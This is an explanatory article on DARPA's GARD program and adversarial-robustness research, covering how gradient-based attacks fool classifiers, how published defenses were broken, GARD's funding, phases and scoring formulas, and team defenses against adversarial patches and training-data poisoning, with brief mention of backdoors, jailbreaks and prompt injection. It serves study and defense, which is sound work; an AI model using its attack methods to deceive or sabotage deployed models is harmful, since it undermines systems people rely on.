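# DARPA's GARD program and public funding of adversarial robustness research

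## Adversarial robustness and the ways it is funded

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds high-risk research. DARPA asked for proposals in February 2019 and wound the program down in fiscal 2024. It paid universities and companies to work on adversarial robustness, which is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has altered its inputs or training data to mislead it. Other government agencies and some private foundations have funded university groups working on the same problem, on quite different terms.

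### How a small change flips a label

Research on adversarial robustness starts from the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Even a linear classifier, about the simplest kind of model, can be fooled this way. Suppose one has to tell photographs of stop signs from photographs of speed-limit signs, and each photograph has 1,000 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight learned in training and adds up the products. A total above zero means "stop sign", and a total below zero means "speed limit". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that one photograph of a stop sign has a total of +0.6.

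An attacker who knows the weights may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand of them lower it by 1, from +0.6 to −0.4, and the label flips to "speed limit". Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.03, because its upward and downward changes mostly cancel.

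Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form. If the largest allowed change to an input value is ε, the number of values is n and the average size of a weight is m, the attacker can shift the total by εmn. The limit on any one pixel stays fixed while the shift grows with the number of pixels, which is why images are so exposed. They tried it on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel the error rate rose to 99%. (That is a much larger change than 0.01, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read them easily.)

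Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The attacker uses the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, showing how fast the model's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Their method takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs. Later attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the image back within the allowed limit whenever it goes outside. All these attacks need a usable gradient, and much of the field's early trouble came from defenses that merely removed it.

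### Attacks and defenses

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small colored square. Attackers can also use physical objects, such as an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a vision model miss or mislabel what is in a scene. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes two similar attacks: eyeglass frames that let the wearer pass for someone else in a face-recognition system, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misidentify road signs. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, used the similar case of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model read as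 a 45 mph limit.

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In the example above, the attacker knows the weights, may change each pixel by 0.01 and wants any wrong label. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. A transfer attack doesn't even require queries. The attacker builds a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it and relies on the real model making the same mistakes.

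Most of the literature assumes a white-box attacker in order to test systems against the worst case, according to NIST. Actual criminals seem to use simpler methods. NIST cites an examination of 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial, and their makers had cropped, masked or blurred them without computing any gradient. Robustness to tiny optimized changes is therefore better understood as a test of whether anyone knows how to secure a model at all than as protection against current attacks.

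Adversarial training defends a model by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 to cut one network's error rate on their adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the output. One common version, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority answer. According to NIST, both kinds of defense reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and methods that formally verify a network require heavy computation.

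### The record of broken defenses

By 2018 researchers were publishing defenses quickly and others were breaking them about as quickly, usually with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley had used such attacks to get past ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples.

In the best-known study of the period, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They attacked each defense under the threat model stated in its own paper, so that nobody could object that the attack went beyond the defense's assumptions.

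Seven of the nine relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defenses left the model about as vulnerable as before but deprived the attacker of a gradient to follow. Some inserted a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attackers ran the image through the real defense but computed the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. Other defenses transformed the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. The attackers solved this by averaging over many draws. A third group passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The attackers either substituted a simpler gradient or rewrote the problem to avoid the chain.

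Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially. The figures for four of them illustrate the gap between claimed and measured robustness. The rows are not comparable because the data sets and limits differ.

| Defense | What it does to the image | Accuracy under attack, as first claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
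| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | Rebuilds or compresses the image to remove the alteration | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random-resizing defense, dismissed an attack over a larger set of random patterns as computationally impossible. In the published results for thermometer encoding, adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with more knowledge should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than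 the model's robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was 30% accurate under attack, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

Adversarial training was the main defense that held up, and the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT was the best in the group. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, it kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 levels out of 256, a change too small to see. An undefended network gets about 95% of the unaltered photographs right.

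Defenses kept failing even as researchers tested them more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested by their creators with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defenses from the three main conferences and got past every one. The selection was not random, since they wanted a range of ideas, but they made it before they knew the results. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The attacks required no new technique. The defenders had reused attacks that beat earlier defenses without refitting them to their own, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that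 adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure robustness with a standard set of tests.

As Athalye and colleagues pointed out, a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does. The defender's position has not changed much since. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over from one threat model to another, and randomized smoothing typically guarantees robustness only to changes smaller than the eye can detect.

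In its 2019 solicitation for the program, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA described an arms race in which attackers kept winning and a research community that was "increasingly pessimistic". It wanted to fund general defenses grounded in theory.

### Three kinds of money

A DARPA program begins with a program manager's view of a problem. GARD's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, held that the field had rushed machine learning into use while paying little attention to its weaknesses. The agency turns a manager's view into a solicitation that sets out the problem, the schedule and the measures of success, and research groups compete to work on parts of the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for Congress, program managers can consult outside reviewers but do not have to, and with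 their superiors' agreement they in effect decide which projects to start and stop.

At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, applicants, by contrast, choose the research question within the bounds of a program. According to the Congressional Research Service, NSF program managers mostly inherit existing programs and must convene panels of scientists, whose rankings largely determine who gets the money. A private foundation answers to neither Congress nor a panel. It can invite a proposal from one professor on a subject its staff consider important, and the terms vary from grant to grant.

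Funders also differ in how long their money lasts. DARPA planned GARD for 48 months, in one phase of 12 months and two of 18, and reserved the right to make work beyond any phase optional, so a group could not count on the full four years. DARPA program managers generally stay three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. A program may therefore outlast the manager who thought of it, and a successor need not start another on the same subject. NSF grants also expire (a CAREER award, for junior faculty, runs for five years), but the standing program usually remains and the group can apply to it again. Renewal by a foundation depends on whether its staff still think the subject matters.

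DARPA checks results much more closely than the other funders. GARD's solicitation called for a government evaluator to test the defenses on software built by a separate contractor. Research teams had to attend two review meetings a year, speak with the program manager monthly, and submit monthly financial reports and quarterly technical ones. NSF and most foundations scrutinize proposals before the award, then rely largely on journal and conference referees to check the results. Those referees can miss serious faults, as ICLR's did when they accepted all seven of the defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. But Athalye and colleagues, who found the fault, were also working on ordinary grants; they thank NSF, the chip company Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation. An independent evaluator was a sensible response to these failures, but if Tramèr and colleagues are right that each defense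 needs its own attack, the reliability of the evaluator's results depends on how much effort goes into breaking each defense.

In all three cases, the money buys much the same things for a university group, mostly the time of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, with some equipment and travel. The obligations differ. DARPA expected not to restrict publication, but it wanted source code as well as papers and asked bidders to price their labor hours task by task. According to DARPA's web page *Our Mission*, the agency also runs prize challenges and small "seedling" projects, though a place in a program is more useful to a group that needs several years of salaries. NSF grants have looser conditions, and groups combine them freely. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), a study of how to attack defenses that obfuscate gradients, credits three NSF grants, one of them a CAREER award,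 and a supercomputer that NSF had helped pay for. When funding is combined like this, it is hard to tell what any one grant caused.

Other funding sources also help a group when one ends, though only up to a point. An American doctorate commonly takes five years or more, longer than GARD was meant to last, so a professor who hires students with a program's money has to find other funding before they finish. The next funder may want a different subject, and as GARD was ending, many funders wanted work on language models. The group can then look elsewhere for money to continue its old work, or change its work to suit the funder. Which of these did the robustness groups do, and would they have done it anyway?

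## What GARD set out to do

University groups that took GARD money agreed to work on a problem that DARPA had already defined, including the formulas for judging the results. The definition is in solicitation HR001119S0026, dated February 12, 2019, with full proposals due April 11. DARPA ruled out proposals for gradual improvements to existing methods and for defenses against one specific attack.

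GARD had three objectives. The first was a theory of what makes machine-learning systems more or less vulnerable to deception. The second was a set of defense algorithms based on general principles and effective against broad classes of attack. The third was an evaluation framework built around realistic scenarios, so that users could find out which defense works best in a given situation with the resources available.

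The case for theory is that tests can only cover attacks someone has already thought of. Bruce Draper, who managed the program for most of its duration, told Federal News Network that he worried about "the attack we haven't thought of yet" and wanted a theory that covered every possible one. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast episode, he said that cryptographers can calculate how much protection a longer key adds, but nobody could do the same for a machine-learning model. With about a year of the program left, he thought practice was still ahead of theory.

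Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, hoped biology might supply some of the ideas. In DARPA's announcement of GARD, she pointed to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. DARPA welcomed such proposals but said it would judge them only by how well they defended AI systems.

### Start date and managers

DARPA posted its first notice about GARD on January 24, 2019, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. It announced the program publicly on February 6 and issued the solicitation on February 12. Bidders had to assume a start date of December 1, 2019, and by April 2020 Biometric Update had covered one of the winning teams in *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing*. Several news reports wrongly date GARD to January 2022, about three years too late, including ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting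 Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) and The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries*. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, also says the research began in 2022.

The error probably began when DARPA (2021) released the program's testing tools to the public on December 21, 2021. Lamar Johnson of MeriTalk reported the release as the launch of the program. In January 2022, *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called GARD a "newly available set of tools". Journalists who returned to the subject in 2024 seem to have dated the program's start from this coverage. But Draper, explaining the tools to Federal News Network, said that GARD had started about two years earlier and had about two years left.

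GARD was a four-year program that began in early 2019 and ran for roughly its planned length. The start date matters because if DARPA had started GARD in 2022, it would have dropped the work after two years, and the program's neglect of language models would be hard to explain.

DARPA named Siegelmann as the technical contact in the solicitation, but Draper, a computer-vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the program shortly before work began. He said in the podcast that another manager had just set the project up and then had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. Draper therefore inherited a design and numerical targets that DARPA had published under someone else. He was still in charge in May 2022, according to DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In 2023 he expected to return to his university within about half a year. In April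 2024, ClearanceJobs attributed a description of GARD's aims to Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA program manager. Velasquez may have taken over from Draper, though ClearanceJobs does not call him GARD's manager.

### Who built and who tested

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas, research and evaluation. The research area had a theory part and a defense part, and a team could bid for either or both. DARPA called the defense part "the heart of the GARD program". In the evaluation area, one team would build the testbed, the software for testing every defense against the same attacks. That team would also implement published attacks and the standard defenses used for comparison. DARPA expected to make several research awards and one evaluation award.

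Theory teams had to deliver papers to DARPA, some of which had to address the program's own test scenarios. DARPA also wanted them to state how well a defense could perform, depending on the threat and the computing resources of the attacker and defender. Defense teams had to deliver working code and say where their methods would fail.

An organization could bid in both areas, but if DARPA chose it for research, it could not work on the evaluation. The reason is that whoever builds the testbed decides how well each attack works and how good the comparison defense is, and both affect every team's score. DARPA also chose a government evaluator, outside the competition, to devise the scenarios and run the tests.

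The separation had limits. Research teams could suggest scenarios and attacks, and DARPA promised them "ample notice" of what they would face.

The 48-month program had three phases, of 12, 18 and 18 months, with a formal evaluation toward the end of each phase and a lighter one near the middle. In phase 1, a defense had to protect a system with one sensor, such as a single camera. Phase 2 added systems with several sensors of the same kind. In phase 3, systems combined different kinds of sensors, such as sound and video, and defenses had to be able to adapt to an attack or gather more data while it was going on.

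The attackers also grew stronger with each phase. DARPA listed black-box attacks among the additions for phase 2 and white-box attacks among those for phase 3, the reverse of the usual academic order. Starting with weaker attackers gave the teams time to build defenses. But a team could spend two and a half years on a defense that worked only because the attacker lacked a usable gradient, and not find out until the last phase.

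### What the teams had to cover, and what they could not do

GARD covered attacks that make a model behave wrongly by manipulating the data it receives. These included evasion attacks, which DARPA called inference attacks, and poisoning of the training data. Research teams could work on either or both. Phase 2 added backdoors to the test scenarios. DARPA also wanted work on tasks other than image classification, such as detecting an object, locating it or predicting what it will do next.

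Each phase of GARD had to include at least one test in the physical world. DARPA considered physical attacks the most important for real systems because they bypass any defense that only protects data already inside the computer. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes the scene before the camera records it. Draper told Federal News Network that earlier academic projects had mostly assumed an attacker who could edit the exact input, and that GARD extended the work to stickers and poisoned training data.

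Every defense team had to work on still images. DARPA thought that much of the earlier research had used data sets too simple to show anything about large systems, so it asked for data on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Each team also had to work on audio, video, or both. The audio tests in phase 1 included telling apart 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent. The video tests required models to identify objects and locate them in three dimensions. There was less earlier research on audio and video than on still images, and DARPA said that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defense against one.

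Text was an optional input. A defense team could add one further kind of input from a list that included text, infrared, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras modeled on the nervous system. The closest task to language in the compulsory program was speech-to-text with a limited vocabulary, which teams that chose audio would work on in the later phases.

DARPA gave sensible reasons for most of what it excluded from GARD. It excluded general robustness to noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance, and methods that only detect an attack because detection may help a defense but does not solve the problem. It left the theft of data from models, and ordinary cybersecurity, to other programs.

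Military data sets and attacks on military systems were also out of scope, because DARPA regarded GARD as basic research. This made it much easier for universities to take part, since they could use public data and publish what they found. But a good score in GARD would not show that a defense worked on the sensors and targets the Pentagon cares about, so someone would have to test that afterwards.

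The most questionable exclusion was the ban on new attacks. DARPA told teams they could not develop novel attacks to advance their research and would have to rely on published ones. The evaluation team would add new attacks as they were published and adapt them to the scenarios. If too few attacks existed for a team's chosen subject, the government would renegotiate that team's statement of work.

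The GARD rule is understandable, since attacks were already plentiful in 2019, DARPA wanted to pay for defenses, and designing attacks is an easier way to get a paper published. But Tramèr and colleagues found that a published attack is a poor test of a defense until someone adapts it to that defense. The rule allowed a team to do this to its own defense only if adapting a known method doesn't count as a novel attack. If it does count, the rule stood in the way of the most useful check a team could make on its own work.

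### How DARPA planned to score a defense

DARPA based its two main measures on four accuracy figures. N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense. P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense, and B is its accuracy under the same attack with a standard baseline defense. DARPA gave Madry's version of adversarial training as an example of a baseline, with the permitted size of change to the input set to suit the data.

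The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is what the new defense recovers divided by what the baseline recovers:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly, and an attack cuts this to 10%. Under the same attack, accuracy is 30% with the baseline defense and 70% with the new one. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 points and the new defense recovers 60 of them, so its DFOM is 60/80, or 0.75. The baseline recovers 20 points, so the new defense's DIBD is 60/20, or 3. A perfect defense has a DFOM of 1, and any defense with a DIBD above 1 beats the baseline.

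DARPA wanted the second measure because some scenarios are harder to defend than others. A DFOM of 0.4 might be poor in one scenario and very good in another. If the baseline also does badly in the harder scenario, dividing by the baseline's result adjusts for the difficulty and makes a defense's performance comparable across scenarios.

Both measures depend on how strong the attack is. Suppose the 70% in the example came from an attack that the evaluators had not adapted to the new defense, and a better attack would cut it to 30%. The DFOM would then fall from 0.75 to 0.25 and the DIBD from 3 to 1, making the defense no better than the baseline. DARPA warned of a related problem with another of its measures, N − M, which is the accuracy still missing with the defense in place. Researchers could game it by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. A defense that does nothing scores zero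 on DFOM, however weak the attack. But DFOM still overstates a defense's strength when the attack works well on the undefended model and fails on the defended one for a superficial reason, as had happened with obfuscated gradients.

Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, although Draper acknowledged in the podcast that robustness comes with a small loss of accuracy. A defense that cut ordinary accuracy from 90% to 72% and held 70% under attack would get the same DFOM as one that held 70% under attack without reducing ordinary accuracy. DARPA said it would also consider false alarms from detectors, computing time, the cost of training and energy use when interpreting the scores, so a team could meet a target and still have a defense that was too expensive to use.

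DARPA also asked teams to report the whole spread of their results, for example as a histogram, because scores differ from one random sample of inputs to the next. It said that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of those results, presumably meaning that nine samples in ten had to reach the target. But a team could pass under the literal wording with most of its samples below the target, since only a tenth of the results lie above the 90th percentile.

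### The targets

The targets rose steeply from phase to phase. The DFOM target was the same for images, sound and video, but after the first phase the DIBD target was far higher for sound and video than for images. The last column, calculated from DARPA's figures, gives the point at which a DIBD target becomes impossible to meet.

| Phase | Input | DFOM target | DIBD target | Target is out of reach if the baseline recovers at least |
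|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images, sound, video | Above 0.3 | Above 1.3 | 77% of the loss |
| 2 | Images | Above 0.7 | Above 2 | 50% |
| 2 | Sound, video | Above 0.7 | Above 10 | 10% |
| 3 | Images | Above 0.95 | Above 3 | 33% |
| 3 | Sound, video | Above 0.95 | Above 100 | 1% |

The DFOM target for phase 3 was ambitious. In the example above, a defense would have to keep accuracy above 86% against an attack that cuts the undefended model's accuracy to 10%. Madry's defense, the best that Athalye and colleagues tested, had kept 47%. Draper said in the podcast that he did not expect anyone to find a single defense that would stay perfect, and he compared the contest to a game of cat and mouse.

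Even a defense that undoes the attack completely can miss the DIBD target if the baseline is good enough. Such a defense brings M up to N, so its DIBD is (N − P)/(B − P), which is 1 divided by the share of the loss that the baseline recovers. This exceeds 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the loss. With a baseline accuracy of 30%, the baseline recovers a quarter of the loss and a perfect defense scores 4. With a baseline accuracy of 40%, the same defense scores 80/30, or 2.67, and misses the target.

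This was a real possibility. Madry's 47% was for small photographs, which an undefended network classifies with 95% accuracy. If an attack reduces that network's accuracy to nearly zero, the baseline recovers about half the loss, and a perfect defense has a DIBD of about 2.02. It would barely pass phase 2 and would fail phase 3. On the larger and more varied images that GARD called for, the baseline would probably recover less, so the target may have been within reach. But that depended on the baseline, which the research teams did not control. If somebody had improved adversarial training during the program and the evaluators had adopted the better version, every team's score would have dropped.

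The two measures are also not independent, because DIBD is the DFOM of the new defense divided by the DFOM of the baseline. Once a team had met the DFOM target, whether it met the DIBD target depended mostly on the baseline. In phase 3, a team with a DFOM above 0.95 would automatically pass the DIBD target for images if the baseline's DFOM was below about 0.32, and could not pass if the baseline's DFOM was a third or more.

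For sound and video, the numbers are hard to take seriously. A DIBD above 100 requires a baseline that recovers less than 1% of the loss, which in the example means a baseline accuracy below 10.8%. DARPA may have reasoned that standard defenses would be almost useless for audio and video because so little work existed on them. But when the divisor is close to zero, small changes in the baseline cause large changes in the score. If the baseline reaches 10.5%, a perfect defense scores 160, and if it reaches 11%, the score is 80. A difference of half a percentage point, which could easily come from the choice of test samples, is enough to turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure.

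The DFOM figures seem best read as a statement of ambition, and the DIBD figures seem to deserve little weight, at least in the later phases. DARPA planned to weigh success or failure against the cost of the defense and the nature of the attack, so it did not treat the targets as strict pass marks.

### The design and language models

DARPA told bidders that phase 3 would run from June 2022 to the end of November 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through that period, in November 2022, and researchers in the field quickly turned their attention to language models and attacks on them.

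In principle, GARD covered jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output it was trained to refuse, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. Both fit DARPA's definition of a deception attack, which was manipulating a model's input to make it behave wrongly. GARD teams could work on text, and at least one did, but only in addition to defending models of images and of sound or video.

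DARPA would also have had to rebuild its way of measuring success. Much of the work on images limited how far the attacker could change each pixel. Text has no obvious equivalent, since someone attempting a jailbreak can type anything. The formulas do not carry over well either. Suppose accuracy is replaced with the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and that this share is 90% without an attack and 10% with one. A "defense" that makes the model refuse every request, harmful or not, raises the share under attack to 100%. Its DFOM is 90/80, or 1.125, which is better than a perfect score, although the model is now useless. An image classifier can't improve its score in quite this way, because it scores only when it gives the right label. With language models, the missing figure for performance on ordinary inputs becomes the most important one.

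In the 2023 podcast, the interviewer asked Draper whether GARD looked at dangerous uses of AI. Draper replied that it dealt with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it is supposed to do, while OpenAI had been concerned with how people might use a system that was working correctly. Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into either category, because the attacker is often the system's own user, and the model does what the user asks while failing to do what its developer intended.

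DARPA's plan tied GARD's university teams to images, and to audio or video, until the end of the program. A team that began publishing on language models in 2022 or 2023 was moving away from the work DARPA had promised to evaluate it on, so its reasons for doing so must have come mainly from outside GARD.

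## GARD's research teams and their results

Universities did most of GARD's research. Bruce Draper told the Open Source Initiative that the program had about 15 partners. Academic groups developed most of the defense algorithms, while IBM, MITRE and the contractor Two Six did most of the testing work. Both American and foreign universities could apply for funding. Company announcements and acknowledgments in research papers identify some of the teams.

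Intel led one team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. Intel described the project as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort that would begin with object detection, which means finding and labeling objects, in still images and video. The team planned to use "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence". Intel did not explain the method, but a real car moves smoothly between video frames and usually sits on a road, while a false object produced by an attack may do neither. According to Intel's *Security in AI*, a note on a demonstration, GARD also produced simulation toolkits that help developers test their models before deploying them.

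The University of Maryland had at least two groups in the program, led by Soheil Feizi and Tom Goldstein. At Johns Hopkins University, Rama Chellappa worked with Feizi on object detectors, and Jeremias Sulam and Raman Arora had a GARD award that supported theoretical work. Somesh Jha's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used GARD money for *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), a study of classifiers that can decline to answer. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), from a Carnegie Mellon group, acknowledged the group's agreement, titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning".

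MIT may belong on the list too. MIT's Aleksander Madry, whose version of adversarial training DARPA had given as an example of a baseline, was one of Tramèr's co-authors on the 2020 study that got past thirteen defenses. The study's acknowledgments cite a DARPA contract without naming the program. If the contract was part of GARD, the program helped pay for some of the best evidence that the kinds of defenses it funded tend to fail.

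GARD was often one of several funders. For *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), Goldstein and a co-author credited GARD, three other DARPA programs, an Air Force program and the NSF. Three papers from Feizi's group list the same NSF CAREER award alongside GARD. Some of the work had little to do with deception. *Boosted CVaR Classification* is about improving a model's results on the examples it handles worst, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

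### Covering up adversarial patches

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) defends object detectors against adversarial patches. It is one of the clearest products of GARD because its creators acknowledge no other funder. A detector uses the whole scene to interpret each part, so a patch in one corner can hide objects elsewhere or make the detector report objects that aren't there. The defense finds the patch, blacks it out and passes the rest of the image to the detector, which needs no retraining.

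A second neural network, the segmenter, first marks each pixel as patch or background. The team trained it on 55,000 images containing patches of 100 by 100 pixels. An attacker who knows about the defense will try to fool the segmenter as well as the detector, so the team then attacked the segmenter and trained it on the resulting images.

The next step repairs the segmenter's mistakes. An algorithm checks every square of a plausible size and blacks out each one that roughly matches the area the segmenter marked. Suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels and the algorithm tolerates an error of 20% of the patch's area. If the segmenter gets no more than 2,000 pixels wrong, the algorithm is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. But the guarantee does not rule out an attack that makes the segmenter do worse than that, so *Segment and Complete* is not a certified defense.

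Liu and colleagues tested the defense on 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a detector finds, outlines and labels objects. The undefended detector scored 49.0 on ordinary images and 14.4 when each image contained a 100-by-100 patch. With the defense, it still scored 49.0 on ordinary images, and it scored 45.0 against an attacker who ignored the defense and 44.0 against an adaptive attack. Adversarial training reached 18.6 under attack and lowered the score on ordinary images to 40.2.

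Most of the benefit came from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. Without that training or the search for squares, the score under the adaptive attack was 18.7. The training raised it to 40.5, and the search for squares added another 3.5 points. The defense also worked on xView, a set of overhead images closer to what a military user might have. A patch cut the score there from 27.2 to 5.3, and the defense raised it to 22.1.

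The evidence from real printed patches is much more limited. Liu and colleagues used 138 photographs from an existing collection and found that the defense cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). The patches targeted other models, which helps explain why they rarely worked even on the undefended detector.

Other researchers soon got past *Segment and Complete* using patches made with an image generator to look like ordinary pictures (*Diffusion to Confusion*, 2023). The defense possibly missed them because its segmenter had learned from patches that look like random noise.

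Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test four years after the original paper. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, they compared 11 defenses using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with pedestrian detection as the task. Averaged over the detectors, the precision score for finding people was 30.7 with no defense, 60.9 with *Segment and Complete* and 76.5 with the best defense, NutNet. *Segment and Complete* ranked sixth of the nine defenses in the main comparison, behind a 2019 method that smooths areas where pixel values change sharply. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, *Segment and Complete* had easily beaten that method.

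*Segment and Complete* made almost no difference against two kinds of natural-looking patch. With the defense, the score went from 73.48 to 73.47 for one and from 71.23 to 71.42 for the other. These patches were weak attacks, since the detectors scored above 70 even with no defense. The result for a pattern called AdvCloak was more worrying, because the detector scored only 4.2 despite the defense.

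Much of this weakness came from the training data, so a user could reduce it without changing the defense's design. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the segmenter on a wider range of patches, the score against AdvCloak rose to 71.3, even though the new training set contained no AdvCloak patches.

Adaptive attacks are harder to defend against. Liu and colleagues tested their defense, *Segment and Complete*, against the strongest adaptive attack they could find, which lowered its score on COCO by a single point. Zheng and colleagues designed their own adaptive attack and found that the defense was "easily bypassed". The two teams used different images and different kinds of patch, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they fit the pattern Tramèr and colleagues had described, in which a defense withstands its creators' adaptive attack but fails against someone else's.

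Few of the alternatives were ready for use either. PAD, a 2024 defense that performed well against adaptive attacks, took about 30 seconds per image. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them from the image, a serious fault in a pedestrian detection system.

### Guarantees against poisoned training data

GARD also supported work on certified defenses. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) described what they believed was the first such defense to cover individual predictions under general poisoning, where the attacker can add or remove any training examples up to a fixed number.

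The method divides the training set into groups and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each image to a group. The rule depends only on the image itself, so an attacker who adds one image cannot change which groups the others go into. To classify a new image, the method has each model predict a label and outputs the most common one.

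Suppose there are 50 models, of which 31 vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other labels. One poisoned training image affects only one group and therefore at most one vote. At worst, it moves a vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 19 by two. After nine poisoned images "cat" still wins by 22 votes to 21, but a tenth image could change the result. In general, the vote can withstand a number of poisoned images equal to half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Changing an existing image counts as a removal and an addition, because the altered image may land in a different group.

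The calculation requires no assumption about how the attacker chooses the poisoned images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors that the attacker can plant only by poisoning the training data.

The drawback of using more groups is that each model gets fewer training images. This hardly matters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Levine and Feizi used 3,000 groups of about 20 digits each. The individual models were right only about half the time, but together they were 93.4% accurate. For at least half of the test images, the label was correct and would have stayed correct even if 509 training images had been added or removed.

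CIFAR-10's small color photographs are much harder to learn from. With 50 groups of about 1,000 images, accuracy was 70.2%, compared with about 95% for a good undefended network, and the guarantee for half the test images covered only nine additions to or removals from the 50,000 training images. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee fell to five changes. The method did somewhat better on German traffic signs, where it was 89.2% accurate and withstood 20 changes to a training set of about 39,000 images.

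*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) built on the method and obtained stronger guarantees by letting each training example contribute to several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defense can achieve. If a model needs *n* clean examples to classify an image correctly and the training set has *N* examples, the conjecture is that the number of poisoned examples any defense can withstand is at most roughly proportional to *N*/*n*.

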